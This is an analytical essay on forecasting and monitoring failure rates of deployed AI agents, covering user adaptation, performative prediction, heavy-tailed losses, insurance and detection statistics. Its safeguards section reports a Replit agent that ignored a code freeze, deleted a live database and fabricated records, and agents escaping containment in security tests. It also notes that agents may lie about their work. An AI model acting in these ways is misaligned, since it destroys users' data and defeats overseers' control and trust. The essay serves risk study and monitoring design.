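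## What happens when people react to the agents and to the forecasts?

People's reactions to agents can change the failure rate even when the model behaves exactly as it did in testing. Users who find that an agent works give it harder tasks and check it less, while attackers reuse prompts that worked before. Developers may also read a forecast of frequent failures and fix the problem, which makes the forecast wrong.

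### Harder tasks and less checking

Suppose a coding agent deletes the wrong file in 5 of every 10,000 short tasks and 55 of every 10,000 long ones, and 10% of its tasks are long. Its overall rate is 1 in 1,000. A new version halves both rates, so with the same mix of tasks the overall rate would fall to 1 in 2,000. But if users are impressed and give the new version more long tasks, raising their share to 30%, the overall rate will still be 1 in 1,000.

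Users seem to be giving agents harder work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied people who use OpenAI's Codex on personal accounts. A language model estimated how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of active users who sent at least one request estimated to take eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. For requests of at least an hour, the share rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

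These are shares of users, not of requests, and someone who sends more requests is more likely to send at least one long one, even if the proportion of long requests stays the same. The number of weekly Codex users also grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026, so many of the people in the May figures were probably not in the December ones.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar shift in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. The estimated value of the average task, based on what a freelancer would charge, rose by 27%, and the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%.

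Experience can also lower the failure rate. In the same data, sessions where the user seemed to be a novice at the task ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for intermediate users and above. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that experienced users of Claude attempt more valuable tasks and are more likely to succeed. The difference in success is about 4 percentage points after adjusting for task type and other factors, according to The Decoder. A forecaster therefore can't assume which way the failure rate will move as users gain experience.

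Supervision changes with experience as well. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users by how many sessions they had completed:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step and intervene when something goes wrong. But the experienced users in the first row had completed about 750 sessions within a few months of signing up, and people that keen may have been more trusting from the start.

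Even people who approve each action by hand may not be checking much. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and start 25% of interactive sessions with the prompts switched off. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had a standing rule that let some commands run without approval, a share growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

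Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in which each session included one prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If people are equally careless with their own projects, the share of dangerous commands that get through would rise from about 83% to 95% over a long session, a relative increase of only about 14% because most already get through at the start.

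Some of this may be fatigue rather than trust. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that software developers who found monitoring and interruptions more demanding agreed more strongly that they approved code they did not fully understand. After a well-publicized accident, people who had trusted the agent might start checking again, while those who were tired of prompts might not.

### Attackers keep what works

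Attackers can change the rate of a behavior much faster than ordinary users can. Suppose that 1 in 5,000 attack prompts works half the time and the others never work. Attackers who choose prompts at random succeed once in 10,000 attempts. If a working prompt then spreads and every attacker uses it, half of all attempts succeed. The success rate has risen 5,000-fold, although the model responds to each prompt as it did before.

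Banks have a milder version of this problem. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on predictions that affect their own outcomes, describes customers who change their financial details to suit a credit-scoring model until the model stops working. The bank can retrain the model, but customers adapt to the new one too.

### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas made the general argument in 1976, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*. Governments were using statistical models to choose between policies. Economists used past data to estimate equations for how people spend, invest and set prices, then ran those equations with a different tax rate or inflation rate. Lucas objected that the equations describe people's decisions, which depend partly on what people expect the government to do. A new policy changes those expectations, which changes the equations, so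 a pattern that held for years under one policy may fail under another.

One of his examples is a tax credit for companies that buy equipment. The leading estimates of its effect assumed that companies regarded any credit as permanent. But companies that expect a credit to end soon have a reason to buy while it lasts. Lucas calculated that switching on a credit that typically lasts one year and then disappears for five would raise companies' desired stock of equipment about 4.5 times as much as those estimates implied. (He thought the true ratio was probably somewhat smaller, because companies can't adjust fully within a year.)

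Something similar could happen with AI agents when a developer changes a default setting. In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic approval the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans, with an automated check to block risky actions. Suppose a forecaster had measured the failure rate in July among people who had chosen automatic approval themselves. Under the new default, the sessions also include people who never made that choice, and anyone might begin to hand over tasks they used to watch closely. Even a perfectly measured July rate could therefore be a bad forecast for September.

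### Forecasts that change the rate

If people act on a forecast, it can change outcomes as a policy would. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. Forecasts about agents will more often be self-defeating, because a high predicted failure rate encourages developers to fix problems and users to be careful.

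Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the data that result from deploying a model with parameters θ. The model is at a stable point if it is the best model for the data it produces, so that retraining on those data would leave it unchanged. They prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β, where:

- ε is the sensitivity, the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model.
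- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss (the measure of error), which must be above zero.
- β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change.

In the simpler case of a single published forecast, suppose that publishing a forecast f leads to an actual rate of a + bf, where a is the rate that would follow a forecast of zero and b measures the reaction to the forecast. The stable forecast satisfies f = a + bf, so it equals a/(1 − b). If the forecaster always publishes the last measured rate, each round multiplies the distance from the stable forecast by b. With squared error as the loss, γ and β are equal and ε is the absolute value of b, so the condition is that b lies between −1 and 1.

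In the table, rates are per 1,000 episodes and the first forecast is 1.2. The mild reaction has a = 1.5 and b = −0.5, and the strong one has a = 2.5 and b = −1.5. The stable forecast is 1 in both cases.

| Round | Actual rate, mild reaction | Actual rate, strong reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1.01 | 2.01 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
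| 7 | 1.00 | 0 |

With the strong reaction, people relax too much after a good forecast and overreact to a bad one, so the rate ends up alternating between 0 and 2.5. (It would go lower, but a rate can't be negative.) The persistence baseline, which did well against OpenAI's simulation, would then be wrong by 2.5 every time. A forecaster who knew a and b could publish 1 and be right. One who didn't know them could instead move the forecast halfway toward each new measurement, and in this example the forecast would quickly approach 1.

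Sometimes no stable point exists. Suppose a company repairs a model whenever the forecast reaches 20 failures per 100,000 replies, and the rate is 30 without the repair and 10 with it. Any forecast of 20 or more then leads to a rate of 10, and any forecast below 20 leads to a rate of 30, so no single-number forecast comes true. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example, in which retraining produces a sequence that alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

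### Are reactions slow enough to model?

One reply is that people usually change their habits gradually, so a forecaster who keeps updating won't be far off. Lucas largely accepted this for short-term forecasts, where he considered his conclusion "of only occasional significance".

Data on agents gives some support for this. The 99.9th percentile of Claude Code turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, with no jump when new models came out, while the median hardly moved from about 45 seconds. Changes in users' conversations also caused only a small part of the largest errors that Williams and colleagues found in OpenAI's forecasts.

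But the longest turns became somewhat shorter from mid-January. Anthropic suggests this was because the number of users doubled within weeks and people came back from the holidays with more limited work tasks. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have been wrong about the direction.

Lucas argued that people respond at once to some policy changes, such as a tax announced as temporary, and called the hope that reactions would always be slow "false and misleading." A new default setting could have the same immediate effect. He thought responses were easiest to predict when the authorities announced a clear rule that people understood, and nearly impossible to predict when they made a series of unexplained decisions.

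Economists also tried to include the reaction in the forecast. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* proposed simulating a policy with people's changed expectations built in. For agents, this could mean forecasting the mix of tasks separately from the failure rate on each kind of task. In the example of short and long tasks, a forecaster who expected no change in the mix would predict 5 deletions per 10,000 episodes when the real figure was 10. One who guessed that long tasks would grow to 20%, half the real increase, would predict 7.5 and halve the error.

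### Scoring a forecast that led to a repair

A forecast that proves wrong because somebody acted on it may have been very useful. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) mentions forecasts of a disease's spread, which can lead to drastic public health measures. If the measures work, the epidemic is smaller than forecast.

Forecasts of AI misbehavior are starting to be used in the same way. OpenAI now includes simulated deployments in its safety review before a release. Its main forecasts for GPT-5.4 were mostly free of this problem because they came too late to affect the release decision.

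Ordinary scoring penalizes a forecast for prompting a repair. Suppose the company with the repair threshold receives a forecast of 30 failures per 100,000 replies and makes the repair, and monitors then count 10 failures in 100,000 replies. That count is about 8,000 times less likely at a rate of 30 than at a rate of 10, so the forecast scores very badly.

The solution is to forecast 30 per 100,000 if the company releases the model as it is and 10 if it makes the repair. Both forecasts can be correct, and the monitors score only the one whose condition was met. The forecaster also has to define beforehand what counts as an intervention. Otherwise they can always blame a miss on some change, as Quetelet could blame the revolutions of 1830.

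Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, distinguishes counterfactuals from forecasts and recommends modeling the policymaker's choice as well. If the rate should be close to 10 per 100,000 with a repair and 30 without one, and there is a 70% chance of a repair, the average forecast is 16. Giving both rates and the probability is more informative, because the actual rate should be close to 10 or 30.

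Conditional forecasts are still hard to score fairly, because developers repair the behaviors that look worst. Suppose two behaviors would each occur 20 times per 100,000 replies without a repair, and the forecasts are 10 and 40. If the company repairs only the second behavior, only the first no-repair forecast can be scored. The forecaster then seems to underestimate risks, and the overestimate goes unnoticed.

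Unlike epidemiologists, AI developers can keep the unrepaired model and replay new conversations with it to estimate what would have happened without the repair. This wouldn't reveal errors in the replay environment. For harmless behaviors, a developer could also leave the repair out of a small random share of real episodes and count the failures there.

Scoring can also reward exaggeration. With the mild reaction in the table, a forecast of 3 failures per 1,000 episodes would make people so cautious that no failures occurred. Its average squared error per episode would be 0.000009. The accurate forecast of 1 per 1,000 would score 0.000999, about 100 times worse, because it gives the same probability to episodes that fail and episodes that don't. Perdomo and colleagues therefore distinguish the stable model from the one with the smallest error after people have reacted. *On the Impact of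 Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) examines how far a forecaster who minimizes that error will shift the outcome. A false alarm that prevents every failure may be welcome once, but users who notice the exaggeration will probably react less to the next forecast.

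## Do rare, very large harms make averages useless?

How often agents fail and how much harm each failure does are separate quantities. In the example where one wrong deletion in 1,000 lost 10,000 hours, months with the same number of deletions differed in total harm by a factor of 20. The forecaster in that example knew the only two possible sizes of loss, but real losses can be any size, and the largest may not have happened yet.

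A failure rate is easier to forecast than expected harm, partly because it can't exceed 1. One more failure in a million episodes changes the rate by one in a million, however bad the failure is. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) point out in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* that harm has no such limit, so a small error in a probability can become a large error in the expected harm.

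AI incidents can become less frequent relative to use while the worst losses grow. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2023 and 2025 an index of AI incidents grew by about 100% a year while an index of AI use grew by about 350%, so incidents per unit of use fell by roughly 80%. Over about the same period, the worst losses seemed to grow. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025 a solar company was suing Google over false claims in its AI search results, which had allegedly cost the company contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. The incident data are too noisy for strong conclusions, as Trout and colleagues acknowledge, and the evidence that the worst losses grew comes from a handful of cases.

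### The Pareto distribution

The standard model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution. In the notation of Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, the chance that a loss exceeds x is

P(X > x) = (θ/x)^α

where θ is the smallest possible loss and the exponent α determines how quickly large losses become rare. Each tenfold increase in size divides the chance by 10^α, so a lower exponent means a heavier tail.

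Suppose that every wrong deletion wastes at least θ = 1 hour and that α is 1.2. The mean loss is αθ/(α − 1), or 6 hours, although half of the wrong deletions waste less than 1.8 hours.

| Cost of a deletion | Share of deletions that cost more | Their share of expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 6.3% | 63% |
| 100 hours | 0.4% | 40% |
| 1,000 hours | 0.025% | 25% |
| 100,000 hours | 0.0001% | 10% |

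One deletion in a million causes a loss of more than 100,000 hours, and these deletions account for a tenth of the expected harm. At 1,000 deletions a month, one this large would happen about every 83 years.

The mean is finite only if α is above 1. When α is exactly 1, losses between 10 and 100 hours are a tenth as common as losses between 1 and 10 hours but ten times as large, so both ranges add the same amount to the mean. Each later tenfold range adds that amount again, so the sum has no limit. The variance depends on squared losses, which grow a hundredfold from one range to the next, so it is finite only if α is above 2.

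### How slowly the average settles

With a finite variance, the error of an average eventually shrinks as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data. When α is between 1 and 2, the typical error of a total grows roughly as n^(1/α), a rule that *How Much Data Do You Need?* (Taleb, 2018) uses to compare distributions. Dividing by n gives the error of the average, n^(1/α − 1). For α = 1.2 this is n^(−1/6), so halving the error takes 2⁶, or 64, times as much data.

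The average also tends to be too low. In the example, a month with 1,000 deletions has a 78% chance of including none that cost more than 1,000 hours. Without such deletions, the expected average is about 4.5 hours instead of 6. In the other months one or two huge losses can push the average far above 6. The low months are much more common, so a typical average is below the true mean:

| Deletions observed | Typical (median) average cost |
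|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.6 hours |
| 64,000 | 5.3 hours |
| 4.1 million | 5.7 hours |
| True mean | 6 hours |

At 1,000 deletions a month, collecting enough records for the second row would take more than five years, and for the third row 341 years. Even in very large samples, the sample average is below the true mean about five times in six.

Smaller exponents make averages less reliable. According to Taleb and colleagues, at an exponent of about 1.13 it would take 10¹⁴ observations to make an average as reliable as one based on 30 draws from a bell curve. Averages can be slow to settle even when the variance is finite. Taleb calculates that a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 3 requires 543 observations to reach the same reliability.

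Forecasters can still estimate how likely a very large loss is. If α = 1.2 is right, a month with 1,000 deletions has about a 1.6% chance of including one that causes a loss of more than 10,000 hours. But Taleb and colleagues consider such probabilities nearly useless for managing risk, because they don't show how far a loss will exceed the threshold. In this example, the mean loss from deletions above 10,000 hours is 60,000 hours.

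### Exponents of real losses

Chen and Wang collected estimates for many kinds of loss, and a large share of them are below 1.

| Kind of loss | Estimated exponent |
|---|---|
| Cyber losses | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Nuclear power accidents | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Fighting wildfires in Alberta | About 0.85 |
| Banks' operational losses, by business line | 0.7 to 1.2 |
| Earthquakes | 0.6 to 1.5 |

Operational losses, from causes such as errors, fraud and system failures, are perhaps the closest comparison to an agent's mistakes. Six of the eight business lines had exponents below 1, but only two were significantly below 1.

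For data breaches, Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, estimated a tail exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1 for the number of stolen identities. With an exponent of 0.7, doubling the length of the period multiplies the total number of stolen identities by about 2.7. *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (2015) adds that the largest breach should account for about 30% of the total.

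The most recent estimate comes from insurance claims. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used a language model to find more than 150 events in claims from 2020 to 2024 that had each hit at least two organizations. Each tenfold increase in the number of victims made an event five to seven times rarer, which implies an exponent of 0.7 to 0.85. They extrapolate that an event with 100 times as many victims as the largest in their data would occur about once in 206 years and cost $100 billion to $250 billion. However, events with the same number of victims can differ tenfold in cost, and five years of claims is a short record for estimating the frequency of such a rare event.

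Other models may fit as well. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) found that, for hacks since 2014, a Pareto distribution with a maximum size was statistically indistinguishable from a lognormal distribution, which always has a finite mean. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) found that the tails differed between types of cyber risk.

No loss can be infinite, because there is only so much money in the world. Chen and Wang accept this but warn that adding a maximum to the model can give unstable or misleading answers. Suppose that α is 0.7 and the smallest loss is $1,000. If no loss can exceed $1 billion, the mean is about $208,000. If the limit is $1 trillion, the mean is about $1.7 million, so the answer depends mostly on a limit that nobody has observed.

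War deaths are one example. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) estimates that the true mean for large wars is three to four times the historical average, and that 96% of wars with more than 10,000 victims are below that mean.

### What the AI incident records can't show

Nobody has a sound estimate of the exponent for harm caused by AI agents. The largest public collections of incidents rarely include reliable costs. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analyzed 1,498 incidents from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology tracker that rates severity on an ordered scale for each of ten kinds of harm. These ratings can show which harms are most concentrated in a few severe cases, but estimating an exponent requires knowing how many times worse one incident is than another.

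The records are also a biased sample. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), an incident reaches a public database only if someone detects the harm, attributes it to AI, records it and reports it, and if the report is then collected for the database and judged relevant. If a dramatic incident has a 90% chance of passing each of these six stages and a dull one has a 50% chance, the database will include about 53% of the dramatic incidents and 1.6% of the dull ones.

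This bias can make a tail look heavier than it is. Suppose each tenfold increase in cost doubles an incident's chance of reaching the database. The recorded losses will then have an exponent about 0.3 lower than the real ones. A real exponent of 1.2 will look like 0.9, which makes a finite mean look infinite. Confidential settlements could have the opposite effect by hiding large losses.

Many databases also depend on news stories. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that the AI Incident Database draws almost entirely on English-language media and reflects reporting habits more than how often harm occurs. The databases rarely record how much people used the systems, so Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, use incident reports to classify causes but refuse to calculate rates from them.

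A larger number of incidents will usually include a larger maximum, so the growth in the worst known losses doesn't prove that the tail has become heavier. If the number of incidents quadruples and α stays at 1.2, the typical maximum still rises 3.2-fold. The worst known losses grew far more than that, from one refund to tens of millions of dollars, but these cases are hand-picked.

There is still some reason to expect a heavy tail, because an agent's customers vary enormously in size. The same wrong deletion might set a freelancer back an afternoon and cost a bank millions of dollars. Gabaix (2011) showed in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* that the ups and downs of individual firms don't average out across an economy when a few firms are very large. Those of the 100 largest American firms seem to explain about a third of the variation in the country's output growth. In Maillart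 and Sornette's data, the largest possible breach grew about 20-fold for every tenfold increase in an organization's size. Agents might be different if large companies mostly give them small, well-separated tasks.

### What insurers are doing

Insurers depend on the law of large numbers, so their treatment of AI is a practical test of whether its losses average out. Suppose 10,000 clients each have a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. The insurer expects to pay $100 million. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation is only $10 million, and $130 million will cover the claims in almost every year.

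Heavy tails weaken this protection and can reverse it. An insurer is normally much safer taking 1% of each of 100 independent risks than all of one. If α is 1.2, spreading the risk reduces the chance of a very large loss by only about 60%. If α is 0.7, it makes such a loss about four times as likely, because the insurer is now exposed to 100 possible disasters and even 1% of one can be enormous. According to Trout and colleagues, new policies can then increase exposure to catastrophe faster than they increase premium income.

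In late 2025, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion would apply to any claim resulting from any use of AI.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the United States, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury, which includes harms such as defamation. Jergler (2026) reports in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* that more insurers were filing to use these exclusions by August. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, describes exclusions spreading through professional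 liability policies too.

Most insurers have not made clear whether they cover AI, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in older policies that neither included nor excluded that risk. Insurers call this silent coverage, and they have not charged for the risk.

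Insurers worry most about a single fault that affects thousands of clients. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a badly calibrated inspection system that passes a whole production run of defective goods, turning one bad unit into thousands of identical claims. In the example of 10,000 clients, adding one client with a $100 million policy could at worst double the expected annual bill. A fault in a model that all the original clients use could cost $10 billion, even though each can claim at most $1 million, because policy limits don't cap the number of claims.

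Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon made the same distinction. In his view, insurers can absorb a very large loss at one company but cannot easily price a provider's mistake that causes "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" (cited in Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*). Three providers account for more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, although many developers keep a second provider's model as a backup.

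The exclusions don't prove that AI losses have a heavy tail. An insurer with no loss history might refuse even a risk without one, and some exclusions cover small claims as well as catastrophes. Other companies do sell AI insurance. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year. Since 2018, the reinsurer Munich Re has covered losses from models whose performance declines, and Armilla began selling AI liability insurance through Lloyd's of London in 2025. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, but relied mostly on public descriptions, which may overstate what the contracts cover.

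Some people in the industry want fewer blanket exclusions. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said they could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* argues that insurers should reward careful clients instead. Trout and colleagues think that private insurers could offer policies with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030, but only if the industry builds shared infrastructure, such as a common database of incidents. For now, they advise insurers to exclude some shared failures, such as those of a model provider. They expect almost no private cover for catastrophes above $50 billion and suggest that governments take on part of that risk.

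### Capping the harm from one episode

A policy limit makes the insurer's costs more predictable, but somebody else bears the rest of the loss. Limiting what the agent can do can reduce the harm itself. Pan and colleagues recommend giving an agent as little authority as an untrusted software account, with independent checks on risky actions and a way to reverse them. A company might limit an agent's spending to $500 per episode, or keep hourly backups that the agent cannot reach. With those backups, a deletion would destroy at most an hour of work, though restoring the files would also take time.

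The next table again covers wrong deletions with α = 1.2 and an average of 1,000 a month, assuming that the deletions are independent and that any deletion that would cost more than the cap costs exactly the cap.

| Cap on each deletion | Expected monthly harm | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 4,000 hours | 310 hours (8%) |
| 1,000 hours | 4,700 hours | 790 hours (17%) |
| 10,000 hours | 5,200 hours | 2,000 hours (38%) |
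| None | 6,000 hours | Infinite |

A cap of 1,000 hours prevents only about a fifth of the expected harm, but it makes the monthly total reasonably predictable and restores the usual rule that four times as much data halves the error. This holds even with α = 0.7, where the uncapped mean is infinite. With the cap, the expected monthly harm is then about 24,000 hours, with a standard deviation of 14% of the mean. As long as the controls work, the cap limits the harm itself, unlike a maximum that a statistician adds to a model.

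Limits on an agent's actions have to be in software that the agent can't override, because an agent may not follow instructions. Trout and colleagues describe a coding agent from the company Replit that was ordered to freeze all changes, but deleted a live database and invented about 4,000 records. Software limits may also fail. Pan and colleagues cite security tests in which agents escaped from environments meant to contain them.

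Some harms are also hard to cap. A spending limit would not have prevented the losses that the solar company blamed on Google's search results, because text alone caused those losses. Restoring a backup can't make a leaked secret private again, and bad medical advice may cause harm before anyone notices.

A cap on each episode doesn't cap the total, either. If a bad update made all of the roughly 1,400 episodes an hour delete the wrong file, a cap of 1,000 hours per deletion would still allow 1.4 million hours of harm in the first hour. The company would also need a circuit breaker, an automatic control that stops all the agents when failures pass some threshold. Normally there are one or two wrong deletions an hour, so a breaker set at 50 an hour would almost never stop the agents unnecessarily. After a bad update, it would limit the harm to about 50,000 hours, plus whatever the running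 agents did before they stopped.

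## What should people who monitor deployed agents measure?

A circuit breaker that stops every agent after 50 wrong deletions in an hour works only if the company can count wrong deletions within the hour. Many failures are harder to count. An agent that lies about its work produces no error message, so a person or another model has to read the episode to find the lie.

### What developers count now

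Companies can estimate such rates by sampling conversations, removing details that identify the user, and having a language model sort them into categories. Williams and colleagues did this for ChatGPT and reported only totals and comparisons. They kept the grading instructions fixed, so a change in definitions could not be mistaken for a change in behavior.

Besides business accounts and Codex, their sample left out temporary chats, employees' conversations, and requests that other companies' software sends to OpenAI's models. Agents do much of their work in this excluded traffic. If it made up 40% of all episodes and failed five times as often as the sampled traffic, a measured failure rate of 10 per 100,000 would mean a true rate of 26 per 100,000.

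Some estimates concern the users instead of the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how often people show signs of serious distress.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

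One column measures users and the other measures messages, so somebody who shows signs once in a week counts as one user, however many ordinary messages they also send. The definitions in the second row also differ, as the user figure covers only people who show explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

We would also need the share of such messages that get a bad answer to know how often the model fails these people. OpenAI estimated that an update had cut that share by 65% to 80%, but it didn't publish the share itself. The size of the improvement depended on the measure. For psychosis and mania, the estimated reduction in real use was 65%. Clinicians who judged answers to difficult conversations found 39% fewer bad ones from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o. On an automated test, the share of bad answers fell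 from 73% with the previous GPT-5 to 8% with the updated model, a drop of 89%.

OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change estimates of such rare events. Suppose that 1 message in 10,000 shows real signs of psychosis or mania, and that a classifier catches 90% of these but also flags 0.1% of all other messages. In 10,000 messages it will flag about 11, of which only about one will be real. If it instead flags 0.12% of the other messages, the total will rise by about two, while doubling the number of real cases would raise it by only about one.

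Companies have to review agents' actions faster than this, because an agent can do damage during the review. In August 2026 OpenAI announced new controls for models it is developing and testing. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, automated systems follow a model's reasoning and tool use in real time. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is false, OpenAI halts the process.

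### How many episodes does it take?

Suppose that a failure normally occurs in 10 of every 100,000 episodes, and a company wants to know whether the rate has doubled. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and it wants an 80% chance of noticing a real doubling. (Statisticians call the second figure the power of the test.) If p₀ is the old rate and p₁ the new one, the number of episodes it has to grade is roughly

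n = (1.645√p₀ + 0.842√p₁)² / (p₁ − p₀)²

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on a standard bell curve that leave 5% and 20% in one tail. For a doubling from 10 to 20 per 100,000, n is about 80,000.

In 80,000 episodes, the company expects 8 failures at the old rate and 16 at the new one. If it raises the alarm at 13 or more, it has a 6% chance of a false alarm and an 81% chance of catching the doubling. (Failures come in whole numbers, so meeting both targets exactly takes about 91,000 episodes.)

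| Normal rate per 100,000 | Episodes to detect a doubling | A 50% rise | A 20% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8,000 | 29,000 | 165,000 |
| 10 | 80,000 | 290,000 | 1.6 million |
| 1 | 800,000 | 2.9 million | 16 million |

The table's figures are for a company that knows the old rate exactly and whose normal rate stays constant. If the company has to estimate the old rate from an earlier sample of the same size, detecting a doubling from 10 to 20 takes about 185,000 episodes in each sample. If the normal rate typically drifts by 10% from month to month, a 20% rise is only twice the usual movement, and collecting more episodes won't make it stand out clearly.

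A company that runs a million episodes a month will grade 80,000 in two and a half days if it grades all of them, and in eight months if it grades a random 1%.

The company can do better by grading suspicious episodes more often and then correcting the estimate for the uneven sampling, which Williams and colleagues suggest for replayed conversations. Suppose a filter that takes little compute marks 2% of the million episodes as suspicious, and these include 90 of the month's 100 failures. The company grades all 20,000 and a random 1% of the rest, 29,800 in total. It will find at least 90 failures, while a purely random sample of that size would contain about three. Each failure found in the 1% sample counts as about 100 in the estimate, so the estimated total is still rough. The company also has to check that the filter keeps marking the same share of failures.

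### Faults in small groups

An overall average can hide a serious fault. Suppose the same company has a customer who accounts for 1% of its million episodes, and a fault multiplies that customer's failure rate by ten. The customer's expected failures rise from 1 to 10, and the company's total from 100 to 109. The total normally varies by about 10, so nobody would notice the increase. The change is obvious in the customer's own count, because chance alone would produce ten or more failures about once in 9 million months.

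The company should therefore split its counts by features that episodes share, such as the model version, server, customer, settings and type of task. Anthropic's misrouted requests went to particular servers, and most mentions of goblins by OpenAI's models came from a single personality setting.

Splitting the rates by task also separates changes in the agent from changes in the work it is given. When users give a better version harder work, as in the earlier example of short and long tasks, the overall rate may stay the same, but the rates for each type of task will show the improvement.

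But more groups mean more false alarms. If the million episodes fall into 100 equal groups with one expected failure each, an alarm set at four failures will go off wrongly in about two groups every month. An alarm set at six will produce a false alarm in only about 6% of months, and it has a 93% chance of catching a tenfold rise in one group but less than a 2% chance of catching a doubling. A company can't expect to find small changes quickly unless it looks at the whole population, so in small groups it should look for large ones.

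### Do the counts vary too much?

Before setting an alarm, the company needs to know how much its counts normally vary. Lexis's dispersion test can show this. For daily counts, the test statistic is the sample variance divided by the mean. This ratio is near 1 when failures are independent and occur at a constant rate.

Here are invented counts for two agents over ten days. Both had 100 failures and worked on the same number of episodes every day.

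| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 7 | 12 | 10 | 5 | 14 | 9 | 13 | 11 | 6 | 13 | 1.0 |
| Agent B | 6 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 22 | 19 | 8 | 10 | 6 | 3.3 |

Agent A's counts look uneven but vary as much as we would expect by chance. With ten days of data, chance produces a ratio above 1.9 about 5% of the time and a ratio of 3.3 less than once in 2,000. Something therefore changed for agent B, most obviously on days 6 and 7. The test doesn't show whether the cause was a faulty update, an unusual batch of work or a change in the grader.

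Pan and colleagues ran this test on records from driverless cars in California. From December 2017 to November 2019, four companies reported 479 disengagements, which are times when a car left autonomous mode. The researchers fitted a steady monthly trend to each company's disengagements per mile, then measured the variation around it.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Dispersion ratio |
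|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | 2.03 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | 1.09 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | 2.99 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | 1.12 |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate, so ranking the companies by raw counts would have put the best one last. Its rate also seemed to be falling by about 2% a month, nearly two standard errors from zero. But a dispersion ratio of 2.03 makes the standard error 1.4 times as large, so chance could easily have produced the decline. Pan and colleagues concluded that the honest response was to keep monitoring and not to report progress. A company that ignores extra variation in its agents' failures will mistake chance for real change, and its alarms will go off far too often.

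### Alarms that add up small signs

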